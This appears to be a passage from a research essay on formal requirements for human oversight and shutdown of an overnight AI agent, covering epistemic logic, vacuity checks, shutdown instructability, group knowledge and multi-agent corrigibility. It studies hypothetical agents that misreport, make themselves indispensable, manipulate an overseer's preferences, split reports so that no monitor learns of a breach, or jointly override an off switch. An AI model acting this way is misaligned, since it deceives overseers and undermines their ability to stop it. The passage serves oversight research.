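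Even when the agent can't guarantee that the engineer will form a false belief, she may be unable to guarantee that she'll avoid one. Suppose the agent can leave the evidence of a breach in either of two logs, and the engineer has time to check only one. The agent can't be sure of deceiving her, because she might check the log it chose, and she can't be sure of finding the evidence, because she might check the other one. Wang proves the general point with a coin-matching game of the same form.

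In another respect, the ban is too strict. If the engineer has only the agent's word and always believes it, even a truthful agent violates the ban, because it could leave its scope and still send "clean". The formula tests the whole arrangement, so a tamper-proof log that she can always read may satisfy it even if the agent often lies.

Several systems may also be able to guarantee a false belief together when none of them can do so alone. This happens if the engineer believes "clean" only when the agent and a separate monitoring program both report it. Wang proves that if a group cannot ensure an outcome, no smaller group within it can either, but a larger group might. The company should therefore apply the ban to the largest group of systems that might cooperate. If that group includes everyone, even the overseer and the environment, any outcome it cannot ensure is impossible. The ban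 then excludes every false belief that stopping is unwarranted, whatever caused it, so a false belief caused by a broken sensor violates it again.

### Influence that nobody can avoid

An agent that informs the engineer necessarily influences her, and if it understands her well, it can predict how. Armstrong argues that we therefore can't simply forbid an AI system to influence people. His example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 decided not to pass on a satellite warning of five incoming nuclear missiles. Suppose Petrov would have passed it on if he had eaten eggs for breakfast instead of porridge, and an AI butler knows this. Whatever the butler serves him, even if it serves nothing, will affect his decision. Keeping the butler ignorant would be foolish. Armstrong instead suggests "a form of indifference", in which the AI knows how its actions affect people's decisions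 but ignores those effects when choosing what to do.

Indifference would be a problem in an agent whose job is to report. Sahbane and colleagues tested something close to it by removing the signaller's influence on the other player's decision during training. In the attack game, this produced an honest signaller. In a second game, the signaller saw a number that the other player had to guess, and it could gain only by influencing the guess. Without that influence, it learned nothing, and the other player got no information. An alternative called shielding, which checks each policy for deception and rejects the deceptive ones, produced honest signallers in both games. But the games were tiny, and the check covered every possible circumstance, which would be impractical in most real settings.

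A better reply is to forbid something narrower than influence. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) defines influence as any change in someone's beliefs or behaviour, and distinguishes it from rational persuasion, which openly uses reasons and evidence, and from deception, which creates false beliefs. A commenter on Armstrong's post suggests that if a shopper ends up with blue shoes whatever he originally wanted, he is probably being manipulated, whereas a good adviser helps him choose according to his preferences. Similarly, the engineer's verdict should vary with w, as it does with the truthful agent but not with the one that always sends "clean".

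Another commenter objects that the shop may really have only blue shoes, so the truth can also lead everyone to the same choice. This is less of a problem when w is a matter of fact. If the agent really leaves its scope every night, the engineer should reach the same verdict every morning. Another objection is that a clever system could manipulate whoever looks for such patterns into missing them. The first commenter accepts this but says he was offering a way of thinking about manipulation, not a definition that could withstand unlimited attack.

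Armstrong's point still mostly applies to how information is presented. An agent that discloses a 2,000-line log must choose the order of the lines. The engineer will see the breach at once if they are sorted by severity, but may never reach it if they are sorted by time. Both logs are complete, and the agent may know exactly what effect each will have. The full-disclosure baseline should therefore require the agent to put first whatever bears most on w, which means considering how it influences her. Another commenter suggests that the butler could tell Petrov how breakfast will affect him, but adds that such explanations have limits when the AI is far more intelligent than the person.

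### What the narrower requirement gives up

The full-disclosure test suggests a narrower requirement, that the overseer should know whether w whenever the agent's observations and her other evidence together settle the question. A broken sensor no longer violates the requirement. But meeting it doesn't guarantee that a willing overseer will stop the system when she should. Suppose the agent leaves its scope on 100 nights, records 94 of the breaches and reports all 94. It meets the narrower requirement, yet on the other six mornings the engineer leaves it running when she should stop it, and the damage may be as bad as if it had lied. Some faults leave no trace that either of them can observe, so no reporting policy could reveal them.

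The narrower requirement could also encourage designers to build agents that record less about their own conduct, since an agent that records nothing has nothing to disclose. So the company should keep the original requirement for the arrangement as a whole and use the narrower one to decide what to repair. If the engineer misses 26 of the 100 breaches and the agent had recorded 20 of those 26, full disclosure would have revealed the 20, but only better sensors could have revealed the other six.

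## Counterexamples: how the requirement can hold while the system is unsafe

Neither the overseer-knowledge requirement nor the ability to stop limits what the agent does. An agent can therefore satisfy

G(⟨⟨h⟩⟩X off ∧ Kw_h w)

and still cause serious damage. There are at least five ways this can happen, and each has a repair with its own cost.

### An agent that switches itself off

On its first night, the overnight agent starts moving the payroll database to a new server. Halfway through, it switches itself off and never restarts. It has broken no rule, so if w means that the agent leaves its authorised scope, w is false at every point and the engineer knows this every morning. She can also ensure that the agent is off at the next step, because it is off whatever she does. The formula therefore holds, even though the unfinished move prevents everyone from being paid.

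The company could require the agent to keep running until someone asks it to stop. If r means "someone has asked the agent to stop", the added requirement is G(off → r). But the agent would then no longer be allowed to stop itself when it notices that something is wrong.

Another repair is to redefine shutdown. Carey and Everitt point out that switching off a system that runs an electricity network could be dangerous, and that a system should ideally hand control back responsibly as it stops. If "off" includes finishing or undoing the database move, an agent that halts halfway never reaches "off", so the formula is false, as it should be. But a proper handover may take hours, so the engineer could no longer guarantee "off" at the next step.

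### An agent that does harm openly

Suppose the agent wipes one server every night and truthfully sends "breach" every morning. Then w is always true, the engineer always knows it, and her switch works. If she presses it as soon as she knows w, she loses only one server. But if the agent wipes every server and every backup on the first night, the switch is useless by the time she reads the report.

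The fix is to make w true earlier, so that stopping is warranted whenever the agent will do harm at the next step unless someone stops it. An engineer who knows whether w is true in this sense can act in time, but she has to know what the agent is about to do, which is much harder than knowing what it did last night. The company could make the agent hold every destructive command until she has read it, but this would delay each command by up to a day.

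### An agent that makes itself indispensable

Now let w mean that people can expect to be worse off if the agent continues than if it stops. The agent rewrites the payroll software so that only the agent can run it. It also loses some employees' files every day, which leaves people 5 units worse off. Stopping the agent would leave them 20 units worse off, because nobody could pay the staff. Continuing is better than stopping, so w is false. The engineer knows these figures, so she knows that w is false. The formula holds, and she correctly leaves the agent running even though it does damage every day.

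Carey and Everitt close this loophole with a condition they call caution, which requires that shutting the system down not leave people below a neutral level of utility, set at 0. The payroll agent fails this condition because shutdown is worth −20. But caution may also exclude a good agent that people have come to rely on. If it has run the payroll well for years and everyone who could do the job by hand has retired, stopping it suddenly might also be worth −20.

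### An agent that changes what the overseer wants

Under the reflection definition, stopping is warranted if informed overseers would choose it after thinking it over. At first, the engineer would stop any agent that read employees' private messages. For three months the agent doesn't read any, but every morning it adds a paragraph to its report about how much faster it could fix faults if it did. The paragraphs are accurate, and she wouldn't stop an agent for arguing its position. By the fourth month she no longer objects to an agent reading the messages. The agent then starts reading them and tells her.

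Every morning, w is false and she knows it, so the formula holds. If the agent had read the messages on its first night, w would have been true.

The company could judge the agent by the preferences the overseer had before it arrived. Let w₀ be the claim that those preferences warrant stopping the agent. From the fourth month, w₀ is true, and she knows it because she remembers what she used to think. So the requirement still holds, but she no longer presses the switch, because she thinks her earlier self was wrong. Someone else would have to enforce the old standard.

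### A model that leaves out the dangerous runs

Suppose an analyst models an agent as sometimes leaving its scope but always reporting truthfully. The formula holds in her model. However, the model doesn't include software updates, and the real agent reports "clean" after any breach that happens during one.

Leaving runs out of the model can remove critical pairs but cannot create them, so it can only make the knowledge requirement easier to satisfy, and a model with no runs would always satisfy it.

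The analyst can protect herself by including more runs than the agent can really produce. If the formula holds for all of them, it also holds for the real ones. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (Gurfinkel and Chechik, 2010) restates the corresponding theorem for temporal formulas about all possible paths. If one model can match every behaviour of another, any such formula that is true in the first is true in the second. Including extra runs can cause false alarms, because a single critical pair that could never occur is enough to make the requirement fail. If the analyst allows for every possible policy, she will find that the agent's reports never give the engineer knowledge.

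### Vacuity checking

In model checking, a program tests whether a formula holds in a model of a system. Engineers call a pass vacuous when the formula holds for the wrong reason. For example, "every request eventually gets an acknowledgement" is true of a system that never receives a request. Gurfinkel and Chechik quote researchers at IBM's laboratory in Haifa, who reported in 1997 that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously when they first verified a new hardware design, and that these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the assumed environment.

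To detect vacuity, the program replaces part of the formula and tests it again. By the original definition, a formula is vacuous in one of its parts if it stays true whatever replaces that part. When the part occurs only once, one replacement is enough. In the example, we replace "eventually gets an acknowledgement" with "false". If the formula is still true, there are no requests. *LASA* (2025) applies vacuity checks to hardware security properties that a language model helps to write. It restates a theorem that detecting vacuity takes at most roughly the time for an ordinary check multiplied by the length of the formula.

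This simple test doesn't work on K_h w ∨ K_h ¬w, because w occurs twice, once with a negation. If we replace w with "true" or "false", the formula holds in every model, so the test would call every success vacuous. Gurfinkel and Chechik use a formula of the same shape to show that repeated parts need a better definition. Theirs handles such cases, but checking it can take exponential time in general. For the knowledge requirement, it is easier to rewrite the formula:

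Kw_h w ↔ (w → K_h w) ∧ (¬w → K_h ¬w).

The half that begins with w requires the engineer to notice when stopping is warranted. Replacing K_h w with "false" leaves G ¬w, so this half is vacuous if w is never true. By the same reasoning, the other half is vacuous if w is never false.

| Agent or model | When is w true? | Does the check find a vacuity? |
|---|---|---|
| Switches itself off | never | yes |
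| Does harm openly every night | always | yes |
| Makes itself indispensable | never | yes |
| Changes the engineer's preferences | never | yes |
| Omits the dangerous runs | sometimes | no |
| Never does anything wrong | never | yes |

The check flags a perfectly behaved agent as well as four of the dangerous ones. It can also miss an openly harmful agent that behaves well for a month before it starts wiping servers. *Temporal antecedent failure* notes a similar difficulty in practice, which is that the people who verify systems don't regard every vacuity as a problem.

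A vacuity is best treated as a sign that the model doesn't test the engineer. *Analysing Sanity of Requirements for Avionics Systems (Preliminary Version)* (2015) suggests adding a requirement that the vacuous reading be false, which here means that w becomes true on at least one possible run. This is a sensible demand on the model, because an analyst can only find out whether the engineer would notice a breach if the model contains one. It would be absurd to demand it of the agent itself, which would then have to be capable of misconduct. Some tools also produce what *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking* calls an interesting witness, which for the engineer would be a run in which the agent leaves its scope and she knows it.

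Vacuity checks are standard in commercial model checkers. According to *Bounded Loops* (2026), no equivalent exists for the software that runs AI agents, where hand-written tests usually decide whether a task is complete. For example, an empty folder would satisfy a rule that every test in the folder must pass.

### Shutdown instructability

Carey and Everitt combine caution with two other conditions. In their model, the system acts, the human decides whether to request shutdown, and the system responds. H = 0 means that she requests shutdown, and S = 0 means that the system and any subagents have shut down. A system is shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

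- Obedience: P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. If she requests shutdown, the system certainly shuts down.
- Vigilance: with probability 1, she requests shutdown whenever her information implies that people can expect to do worse than if the system shut down.
- Caution: E[U_off] ≥ 0. Shutdown itself does no net harm.

The "do" in the obedience condition means that it covers what would happen if the engineer requested a shutdown, even if she never does. Suppose the agent that always sends "clean" would also ignore a shutdown request. It fails the condition even though the engineer never makes one. Carey and Everitt also define a weak version of shutdown instructability, which covers only requests that people actually make. This agent would pass the weak version's obedience condition vacuously.

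They prove that a shutdown-instructable policy is beneficial, meaning that E[U] ≥ 0. Let x be the human's information when she decides, and let A contain every x for which E[U | x] < E[U_off | x]. For any x in A, vigilance implies that she requests shutdown and obedience implies that the system shuts down, so the two expectations are equal. For any x outside A, E[U | x] is at least E[U_off | x] by definition. Averaging over all x gives

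E[U] = Σ P(x) E[U | x] ≥ Σ P(x) E[U_off | x] = E[U_off] ≥ 0.

The second equality holds because a later shutdown can't change the information she already had, and the last step is caution. ∎

The proof also shows that A is empty, because the two expectations can't be both equal and unequal. Vigilance therefore holds vacuously for every shutdown-instructable policy. This is harmless, since A would contain exactly the situations in which people are about to suffer an avoidable loss.

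The indispensable payroll agent shows why the result requires the agent to be cautious. It may obey every request and its engineer may be vigilant, yet people lose 5 units a day. But caution is judged only on average. Suppose that on nine days in ten, shutting the agent down would leave people 1 unit above the neutral level because of work it has already done, and that on the tenth day it would leave them 9 units below. The average is 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, so the agent counts as cautious even though shutting it down would seriously harm people one day in ten.

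Obedience alone isn't enough either. Utility indifference, a proposed design, compensates a system for the reward it loses through shutdown, so that it gains nothing by avoiding a shutdown request. Carey and Everitt describe a case in which such a system still manipulates its overseer, because this earns more reward on its ordinary task. The system obeys every request, but the overseer sometimes fails to request shutdown when she should, and the average utility is −1/4. *Corrigibility Transformation* describes a newer method for giving systems goals that lead them to accept shutdown, and tests it in navigation puzzles and with language models writing code. The systems accepted shutdown, which is encouraging evidence about obedience but doesn't show that people would request it at the right time.

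### Manipulation that remains possible

A shutdown-instructable system may still influence a person's mood, her preferences, or her instructions about anything other than shutdown. The only limit is that it must do enough good to make up for this influence, because otherwise a vigilant person would ask it to stop. In Carey and Everitt's example, a system cures cancer and also manipulates someone into giving it more computing power. It may even manipulate her into being vigilant.

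The agent that wanted to read private messages could therefore be shutdown instructable if its work was valuable enough. Carey and Everitt define the property by what the system does and the results, not by what it intends. This makes the property easier to test, but a system can manipulate people on purpose and still meet the definition.

### Shutdown alignment and the inverted instruction

Constant supervision may be impractical, so Carey and Everitt also consider shutdown alignment, which means that a system shuts down when it should, whether or not anyone asks. Shutdown alignment and caution together also guarantee that a policy is beneficial.

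Carey and Everitt use a chatbot example to show what the requirement leaves out. Half of the chatbot's users value talking to it and get +1 if it continues. The other half don't and get −1. Every user gets 0 if it stops. The chatbot can manipulate users into asking for the opposite of what they want. Carey and Everitt compare a policy that respects and obeys users with one that manipulates them and then does the opposite of what they ask.

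| Policy | User values the chatbot? | He asks it to | It | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respect and obey | yes | continue | continues | +1 |
| Respect and obey | no | stop | stops | 0 |
| Manipulate and invert | yes | stop | continues | +1 |
| Manipulate and invert | no | continue | stops | 0 |

Both policies are shutdown aligned and have an average value of 1/2. The manipulating policy isn't shutdown instructable because it fails obedience. Like the agent that inverts its reports, it preserves the right information in reversed form, but the reversal is in the user's instruction.

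Manipulation works in this example because the chatbot can infer what the user wants from his reversed request. Carey and Everitt prove that a shutdown-aligned policy must be weakly shutdown instructable if it is cautious, doesn't always shut down, controls its own shutdown, and remains uncertain about the human's values. The uncertainty condition means that the system must treat it as possible that shutdown is better whenever the human isn't vigilant or has requested shutdown. The safest course for such a system is to let people give an accurate instruction and then follow it.

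### Non-obstruction

The two chatbot policies differ in their value to the user if he changes his mind. Suppose he now gains 1 if the chatbot runs after he has told it to continue, and loses 1 if it runs after he has told it to stop. The manipulating chatbot runs only when he has told it to stop, which is half the time, so he loses 1/2 on average and would be better off without it.

Carey and Everitt consider a set of possible changes in a person's values and behaviour. They call a system non-obstructive with respect to that set if, under each change, the person does at least as well as she would if the system shut down. They credit the idea to Turner. They prove that a policy is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive under every change that preserves vigilance.

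Suppose a system would ignore a shutdown request in only one rare situation. We can imagine someone who would make that request and be harmed so badly by being ignored that, on average, she would do better if the system shut down. The system obstructs her, even if it serves everyone else well. Carey and Everitt take this as a reason for their strict conditions, but they expect that some existing methods won't ensure vigilance with probability 1.

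Non-obstruction doesn't rule out the indispensable agent, because losing 5 units is better than losing 20. It also doesn't rule out the agent that changed the engineer's preferences, because that agent would have obeyed if she had kept her old preferences and asked it to stop. If she had her old preferences but her new willingness to let it run, she would no longer be vigilant, and the theorem doesn't cover that change.

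### Which additions are still about knowledge

Some of the repairs change only what the engineer has to know or which possibilities she has to rule out. These include adding more runs to the model, making sure that some runs contain a breach, and making w true before the harm occurs. They make the knowledge requirement harder to meet, but the engineer still has to stop the agent.

Caution is a different sort of condition because it can hold or fail regardless of what the engineer knows, and applying it requires a judgement about human utility. But it doesn't fully specify good behaviour, since a cautious agent can still do great damage if nobody stops it. The rule that the agent keep running until someone asks it to stop is also about conduct, and it leaves just as much for an overseer to do.

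Shutdown alignment combined with caution is a much stronger requirement, because people benefit on average even if the overseer is completely deceived. Designers who could guarantee this, or guarantee that the system would never cause harm, would have little need for an overseer. They appoint one because they can't guarantee either outcome.

The company should therefore keep caution as a separate condition from the knowledge requirement. If it combined them and the agent failed the combined requirement, the company wouldn't know whether to improve the agent's reports or train someone else to run the payroll.

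## Proofs about groups: what several overseers must know together

A company may give the overnight agent more than one overseer. Suppose that on some nights a manager orders the agent to restart the payroll server. He knows the bit x, which is 1 if he gave the order and 0 if he didn't. The engineer sees the bit y, which is 1 if the server restarted and 0 if it didn't. The agent should be stopped when the bits differ, because it has then either restarted the server without an order or ignored an order.

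One night x is 0 and y is 1, so w is true. The manager can't tell whether y is 0, which would make w false, or 1, which would make it true. The engineer is equally unsure about x. So neither knows whether w is true, and the same holds for the other three combinations of bits. But if they tell each other their bits, they both know.

### Four kinds of group knowledge

Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, distinguish several ways for a group to know a fact. Applied to knowing whether w, they give four conditions:

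- Someone knows whether w: Kw_1 w ∨ Kw_2 w.
- Everyone knows whether w: Kw_1 w ∧ Kw_2 w.
- The group has distributed knowledge of whether w: D w ∨ D ¬w. Here D φ means that φ follows from both overseers' local states taken together.
- The group has common knowledge of whether w: C w ∨ C ¬w. Here C φ means that everyone knows φ, everyone knows that everyone knows φ, and so on without end.

Common knowledge implies that everyone knows, which implies that someone knows, which implies distributed knowledge. In the two-bit example, the overseers have only distributed knowledge.

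If everyone knows whether w at every reachable point, then the group also has common knowledge of whether w. If w is true at one point, it is also true at any point that one of the overseers can't distinguish from it, because she knows whether w. The same reasoning applies to each further step, whichever overseer can't distinguish the two points. So no chain of such steps reaches a point where w is false, which is what common knowledge of w requires. *Commonly Knowing Whether* (Fan, Grossi and colleagues, 2020) compares five definitions of "commonly knowing whether" and finds that four of them, including these two, are equivalent for knowledge. They are not all equivalent for beliefs, because one overseer may be sure of w while the other is sure of ¬w.

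So if a company requires both overseers always to know whether w, it is also requiring common knowledge, even if it doesn't intend to. On a single night, though, both overseers may know w without it being common knowledge. Suppose the agent emails "breach" to each overseer separately, and either email may get lost. If both arrive, both overseers know w, but the engineer doesn't know that the manager knows. This set-up doesn't meet the requirement that both always know, because on some nights an email gets lost.

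### Matching the knowledge to the way of stopping

How much the overseers need to know depends on how they stop the agent. The table assumes that nobody presses the switch without knowing w.

| How they stop the agent | What they need when w is true | Do they have it in the two-bit example? |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of them may press | at least one knows w | no |
| A designated member presses | that member knows w | no |
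| They share what they saw, then vote | distributed knowledge of w, and sharing that works | yes, if they share |
| Both must press at the same moment | common knowledge that both are pressing, and so of w | no |

If any one overseer may press the button, nobody needs to know that w is false when it is. Suppose the manager watches the mail server, the engineer watches the payroll server, and damage to either warrants stopping the agent. On a night when neither server is damaged, neither overseer knows that the other's server is fine, so neither knows ¬w. Still, neither presses the button, which is the right outcome. Requiring that someone always know whether w is true would be stricter than this arrangement needs.

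With a designated presser, a colleague's knowledge helps only if it reaches her. In the two-bit example, one message from the manager is enough, because the engineer knows whether w is true once he tells her the value of x. But if he tells her only that he doesn't know whether w is true, she learns nothing, since he could truthfully say that every night.

### How separate reports keep overseers ignorant

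A group may have distributed knowledge of a fact that no member ever comes to know. Halpern and Moses give the example of deadlock, in which several programs are stuck because each is waiting for another. The programs' combined information is enough to identify the deadlock, but no single program has enough until a detection procedure collects the information.

An agent that writes the overseers' reports can keep them in this position. Each night it picks a random bit and sends it to the manager. It sends the engineer the same bit if w is false and the opposite bit if w is true. Each overseer sees what looks like a fair coin toss, so neither could learn anything about w from years of their own reports, but together they could find out whether w is true by comparing one night's reports. This uses exclusive-or in the same way as the encryption example, with each overseer holding half of the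 message. An auditor who checked each overseer's reports separately would find no connection with w.

One fix is to send both overseers the same complete report. Halpern and Moses point out that when processors base their knowledge on a common memory, all the levels of group knowledge coincide. But if the agent writes the report, one false entry misleads both overseers, and their agreement is no evidence that the report is accurate.

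Overseers may also need to know what their colleagues have been told. Halpern and Moses explain this with a puzzle about children with muddy foreheads. Alice and Bob are both muddy, and each sees the other's forehead but not their own. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, which both already knew, and asks whether either can prove that their own forehead is muddy. Both say no. When he asks again, both say yes. Alice reasons that if she were clean, Bob would have seen no mud and said yes the first time. Her reasoning depends on knowing that Bob heard the announcement. If the father had told each child privately, without the other noticing, it would not have helped them.

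An engineer reasons similarly when she takes the manager's inaction as a sign that all is well. If the report never reached him, she can't learn anything from his inaction.

### Why unreliable messages prevent simultaneous action

Suppose the agent stops only if both overseers turn their keys at the same moment, and turning one key alone corrupts the payroll data. Neither overseer will turn a key without being certain the other will too. This is the coordinated attack problem, which Gray introduced in 1978 with two generals on separate hilltops. They win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone loses. They can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture.

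General A proposes an attack at dawn, and the message arrives. A doesn't know that it arrived, so B sends an acknowledgement. Now B doesn't know whether the acknowledgement arrived, and A won't attack without it, so B needs an acknowledgement in return. Halpern and Moses prove by induction that no number of messages is enough:

1. With no messages delivered, B doesn't know about the plan, so a coordinated attack is impossible.
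2. Suppose k messages are not enough but k + 1 are. The sender of the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived.
3. Since neither general ever attacks alone, the intended receiver must attack even if the last message gets lost.
4. The last message therefore makes no difference, and k messages are enough after all, which is a contradiction. ∎

The generals can't attack even on a night when every message arrives, because they can't rule out that one was lost. *Common knowledge revisited* restates the two general results behind this. First, whenever the generals attack under a correct protocol, it is common knowledge that they are attacking. Second, when delivery isn't guaranteed, messages can't make anything common knowledge that wouldn't have been common knowledge without them. Delay can be as bad as loss because, according to *A computer scientist looks at game theory*, it can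 never be common knowledge that a message has been delivered if messages may take any length of time.

Designers can avoid the problem by not requiring exact simultaneity. Halpern and Moses define weaker forms of common knowledge for actions that people coordinate eventually or within a fixed time. For example, each key could stay turned for ten minutes, and the agent could stop only when both are turned. The engineer can then turn hers as soon as she knows w and keep messaging the manager. This works if a message is certain to reach him within the ten minutes and he turns his key before they end.

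The company could also let the agent run only while both overseers keep renewing their permission. Either overseer could then stop it alone, and a lost renewal would also stop it, though this would cause some unnecessary shutdowns. Alternatively, the company could accept probabilistic common belief, which replaces certainty with a high probability at each level.

Halpern and Moses also consider when people may act as if something were common knowledge although it isn't. They require that nothing these people ever observe will contradict the assumption. This may be enough for coordination, but it is a poor standard for oversight. An engineer whose agent always reports "clean" may never observe anything that contradicts her belief that it stayed within its scope, even if it didn't.

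### Stopping correctly without talking

Overseers can sometimes stop an agent at the right times even though they never communicate and neither of them knows w. *Do What You Know* analyses machines with several supervisors, each of which sees only some events. The supervisors vote on whether to allow an action, and a "fusion rule" combines their votes. In the version with two supervisors, each has four possible votes:

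| Vote | When a supervisor casts it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| On | knows that the action is acceptable | allows the action |
| Off | knows that it is unacceptable | blocks the action |
| Weak off | knows neither, but knows that if it is acceptable, the other supervisor knows this | blocks the action unless the other votes "on" |
| Abstain | in all other cases | leaves the decision to the other; if both abstain, the action goes ahead |

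Suppose the company no longer minds if the agent ignores an order, so w is true only if the agent restarted the server without being ordered to. The overseers vote each morning on whether to let the agent continue.

| Order given? | Server restarted? | Manager votes | Engineer votes | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | on | weak off | continues |
| yes | no | on | on | continues |
| no | yes | weak off | weak off | stops |
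| no | no | weak off | on | continues |

The agent stops exactly when it should, even though neither overseer knows w in the third row. The engineer sees the restart and reasons that if there was an order, the manager will vote "on" and overrule her.

The same votes fail in the original example, where w is true whenever the bits differ. When the bits match, neither overseer knows that they match, so neither can count on the other to vote "on". Both abstain every morning, and the agent always continues. For this voting rule, correct control is possible if and only if a condition called inference-observability holds. Whenever the action is unacceptable, some supervisor must know that if it were acceptable, one of them would know. *Do What You Know* restates this condition so that each line corresponds to one of the votes, making it easier to see what knowledge is missing when the condition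 fails. A different fusion rule would solve the two-bit example. Each overseer could submit a bit to a machine that stopped the agent when the bits differed.

*Do What You Know* also corrects an earlier version of the condition, which required the right votes even after unacceptable events that correct voting would have prevented. The correction removes histories containing such events from what the supervisors consider possible. This is reasonable while every earlier vote has been right, but the analysis then offers no guidance after a mistake. An overseer who may have missed a breach last night still has to decide what to do this morning, so her model should include the history in which she missed it.

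### Overseers that are AI systems

One of the overseers could be an AI monitor that reads the agent's logs. The definition of K still applies, with the monitor's current input, stored notes and learned parameters as its local state. Under this definition, a monitor whose input includes a tamper-proof record of a breach knows w even if it outputs "no problem". Its verdict is therefore better treated as a belief than as knowledge.

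*Linear Temporal Public Announcement Logic* (Dehkordi, Alizadeh and Movaghar, 2020) instead defines a classifier's knowledge about an input as the set of labels it gives to that input and to others close to it. A group pools its knowledge by keeping only the labels that appear in every member's set, and an answer counts as verified if exactly one label is left. Suppose that after a breach, one monitor's set contains both "clean" and "breach", while another's contains only "clean". The group's verified answer is then "clean", which is false. This method can measure how stable and consistent the monitors' answers are, but not whether they are right.

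The value of a second monitor depends on what it shares with the first:

- If both read the same log, the second adds no distributed knowledge, because any two histories with the same log look the same to both. It may still notice a breach that the first overlooked.
- If both are copies of one model but read different logs, the second adds information. But if the model misreads a certain kind of breach, both copies will misread it.
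- If both are copies of one model, read the same log and always give the same answer to the same input, the second adds nothing.

Suppose each monitor misses 10% of breaches. If their errors are independent, both miss 1%. If instead shared training makes both miss the same 5% of breaches, and their other errors are independent, each must miss about 5.3% of the remaining breaches to reach 10% overall. Both then miss 5% + 95% × 0.053², or about 5.3%. The second monitor therefore catches only about half of the breaches that the first one misses, while a company that assumed independence would expect it to catch nine in ten.

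### A human, an AI and an alarm clock

A person and an AI system may struggle to reach common knowledge even about a very simple device. *Unattainability of Common Knowledge in Asymmetric Games with Imperfect Information* (Farestam and Gurov, 2025) studies an alarm clock with no display and two buttons. "Reset" turns the alarm off, and "toggle" switches it between on and off. The human remembers which buttons she pressed but can't see whether the alarm is on, while the AI can see whether it is on but not which buttons she pressed.

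Suppose the alarm is off in the morning, but the human doesn't know this and presses reset. Both now know that it is off. The AI also knows that she knows, because toggling would have turned the alarm on. But for all she knows, the alarm was on beforehand. In that case, the AI would have seen it turn off without knowing whether she had pressed reset or toggle, and if she had pressed toggle, she wouldn't have known that it was now off. So she doesn't know that the AI knows that she knows.

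Farestam and Gurov prove that each further reset adds two levels of "everyone knows". After n resets, there are 2n levels but not 2n + 1, so resets never produce common knowledge. This count assumes the alarm was off to begin with. If it was on, one reset gives only one level.

The result depends on the two having no way to communicate. A display that both could see, and that each knew the other could see, would give them common knowledge at once. The human doesn't need common knowledge to turn the alarm off, since she knows it is off after pressing reset once. A stop control should work like the reset button rather than a toggle, because an overseer who can't see the system's state learns nothing about it from pressing a toggle.

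### Several agents under one overseer

A group of agents might not accept a shutdown even if each agent would accept it by itself. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) let each agent act immediately, wait for a human's decision, or switch itself off. They call an agent individually corrigible if, when all the others are off, it expects to do at least as well by waiting as by doing anything else. For a group to be corrigible, waiting must be a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent would do better by changing its choice alone. Each agent must also do at least as well by waiting in every other equilibrium.

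In one example, two agents each control one advertising campaign and can override the manager's off switch by launching it directly. The manager knows each campaign's true profit but sometimes chooses badly. If both campaigns run, the result is 40% of the first campaign's value plus 60% of the second's. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48, but is very uncertain about both.

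If the other agent is off, each agent expects 0.49 from waiting and 0.48 from launching, so each is corrigible on its own. But when both wait, the first agent expects 0.39 and could get 0.41 by launching. Once it launches, the second expects 0.10 from launching and only 0.03 from waiting, so it launches too. The first then expects −0.10, but would expect −0.18 if it waited. Both end up overriding the manager, and each expects less than if both had waited. An agent that waits lets the manager run only the other campaign, which the agent expects to lose money.

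Agrawal and colleagues prove that individual corrigibility carries over to the group when the value of acting together is the sum of the separate values. They call this case "knife-edge" because even adding a constant to the sum can stop corrigibility from carrying over. Their model has one human, simultaneous choices and no communication between the agents, and changing any of these assumptions might change the outcome. The result also concerns the agents' willingness to be stopped, not what the manager knows. Still, it is a good reason not to infer from separate tests of each agent that an overseer can stop them all.

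Separate monitoring has a similar weakness. Suppose one agent opens a port in the firewall and another moves payroll data to the server behind it. Either action is harmless alone, but together they expose the data. After seeing its agent act, a monitor that watches only that agent can't know whether w is true. If the company gives each agent its own monitor, it should let the monitors share what they see, or at least let them cast a "weak off" vote. If both agents acted, both monitors would cast that vote and the agents would stop.

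## Probabilistic and game-theoretic models: from certainty to calibrated belief

Under the definition of knowledge used so far, the engineer does not know whether w if there is even one possible exception. Few real overseers could meet that standard. A weaker requirement would let her be unsure, but it would have to state how likely w must be before she stops the agent and how often she may be wrong.

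### How likely harm must be before stopping

In the earlier payoff example, a harmless day is worth +1, a harmful day −5 and a day with the agent off 0. Let w now mean that the agent will do harm today if it runs, and let p be the probability of w given everything the engineer can see. Letting the agent run is worth

(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−5) = 1 − 6p.

This is negative when p is above 1/6, so she should stop the agent in that case. More generally, if a harmless day gains g and a harmful day loses l, the threshold is g/(g + l). With a loss of 500 instead of 5, the threshold falls to 1/501, or about 0.2%.

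With a threshold, she can act sensibly without knowing w. At p = 0.15 she should let the agent run, even though 15 of every 100 such days will be harmful. At p = 0.5 she should stop it, even though half of those days would have been good.

Calculating p requires assigning probabilities to the agent's possible policies. Suppose that the agent leaves its scope on one night in ten, that harm follows on those nights and no others, and that the engineer gives a 1% chance that the agent always reports "clean" and a 99% chance that it reports truthfully. After one "clean" report, p is about 0.1%. After 50 in a row, it is 6.6%, because a truthful agent would rarely go 50 nights without leaving its scope. But repeated "clean" reports can never raise p above 10%, so she never has enough reason to stop the agent.

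### Calibrated but useless

An overseer is calibrated if a fraction p of the cases to which she gives probability p turn out true. If one day in ten is harmful, an overseer who says "10%" every morning is calibrated. But 10% is below the stopping threshold of 1/6, so she never stops the agent and prevents none of the harm.

The table compares her with others over 100 days, 10 of them harmful.

| What the overseer says | Calibrated? | Stops when p is above | Harmful days stopped | Harmless days stopped | Average value |
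|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% every day | yes | 1/6 | 0 | 0 | +0.40 |
| 40% on 20 days (8 harmful), 2.5% on 80 days (2 harmful) | yes | 1/6 | 8 | 12 | +0.68 |
| 12% before harmful days, 2% before harmless ones | no | 1/6 | 0 | 0 | +0.40 |
| 12% before harmful days, 2% before harmless ones | no | 5% | 10 | 0 | +0.90 |

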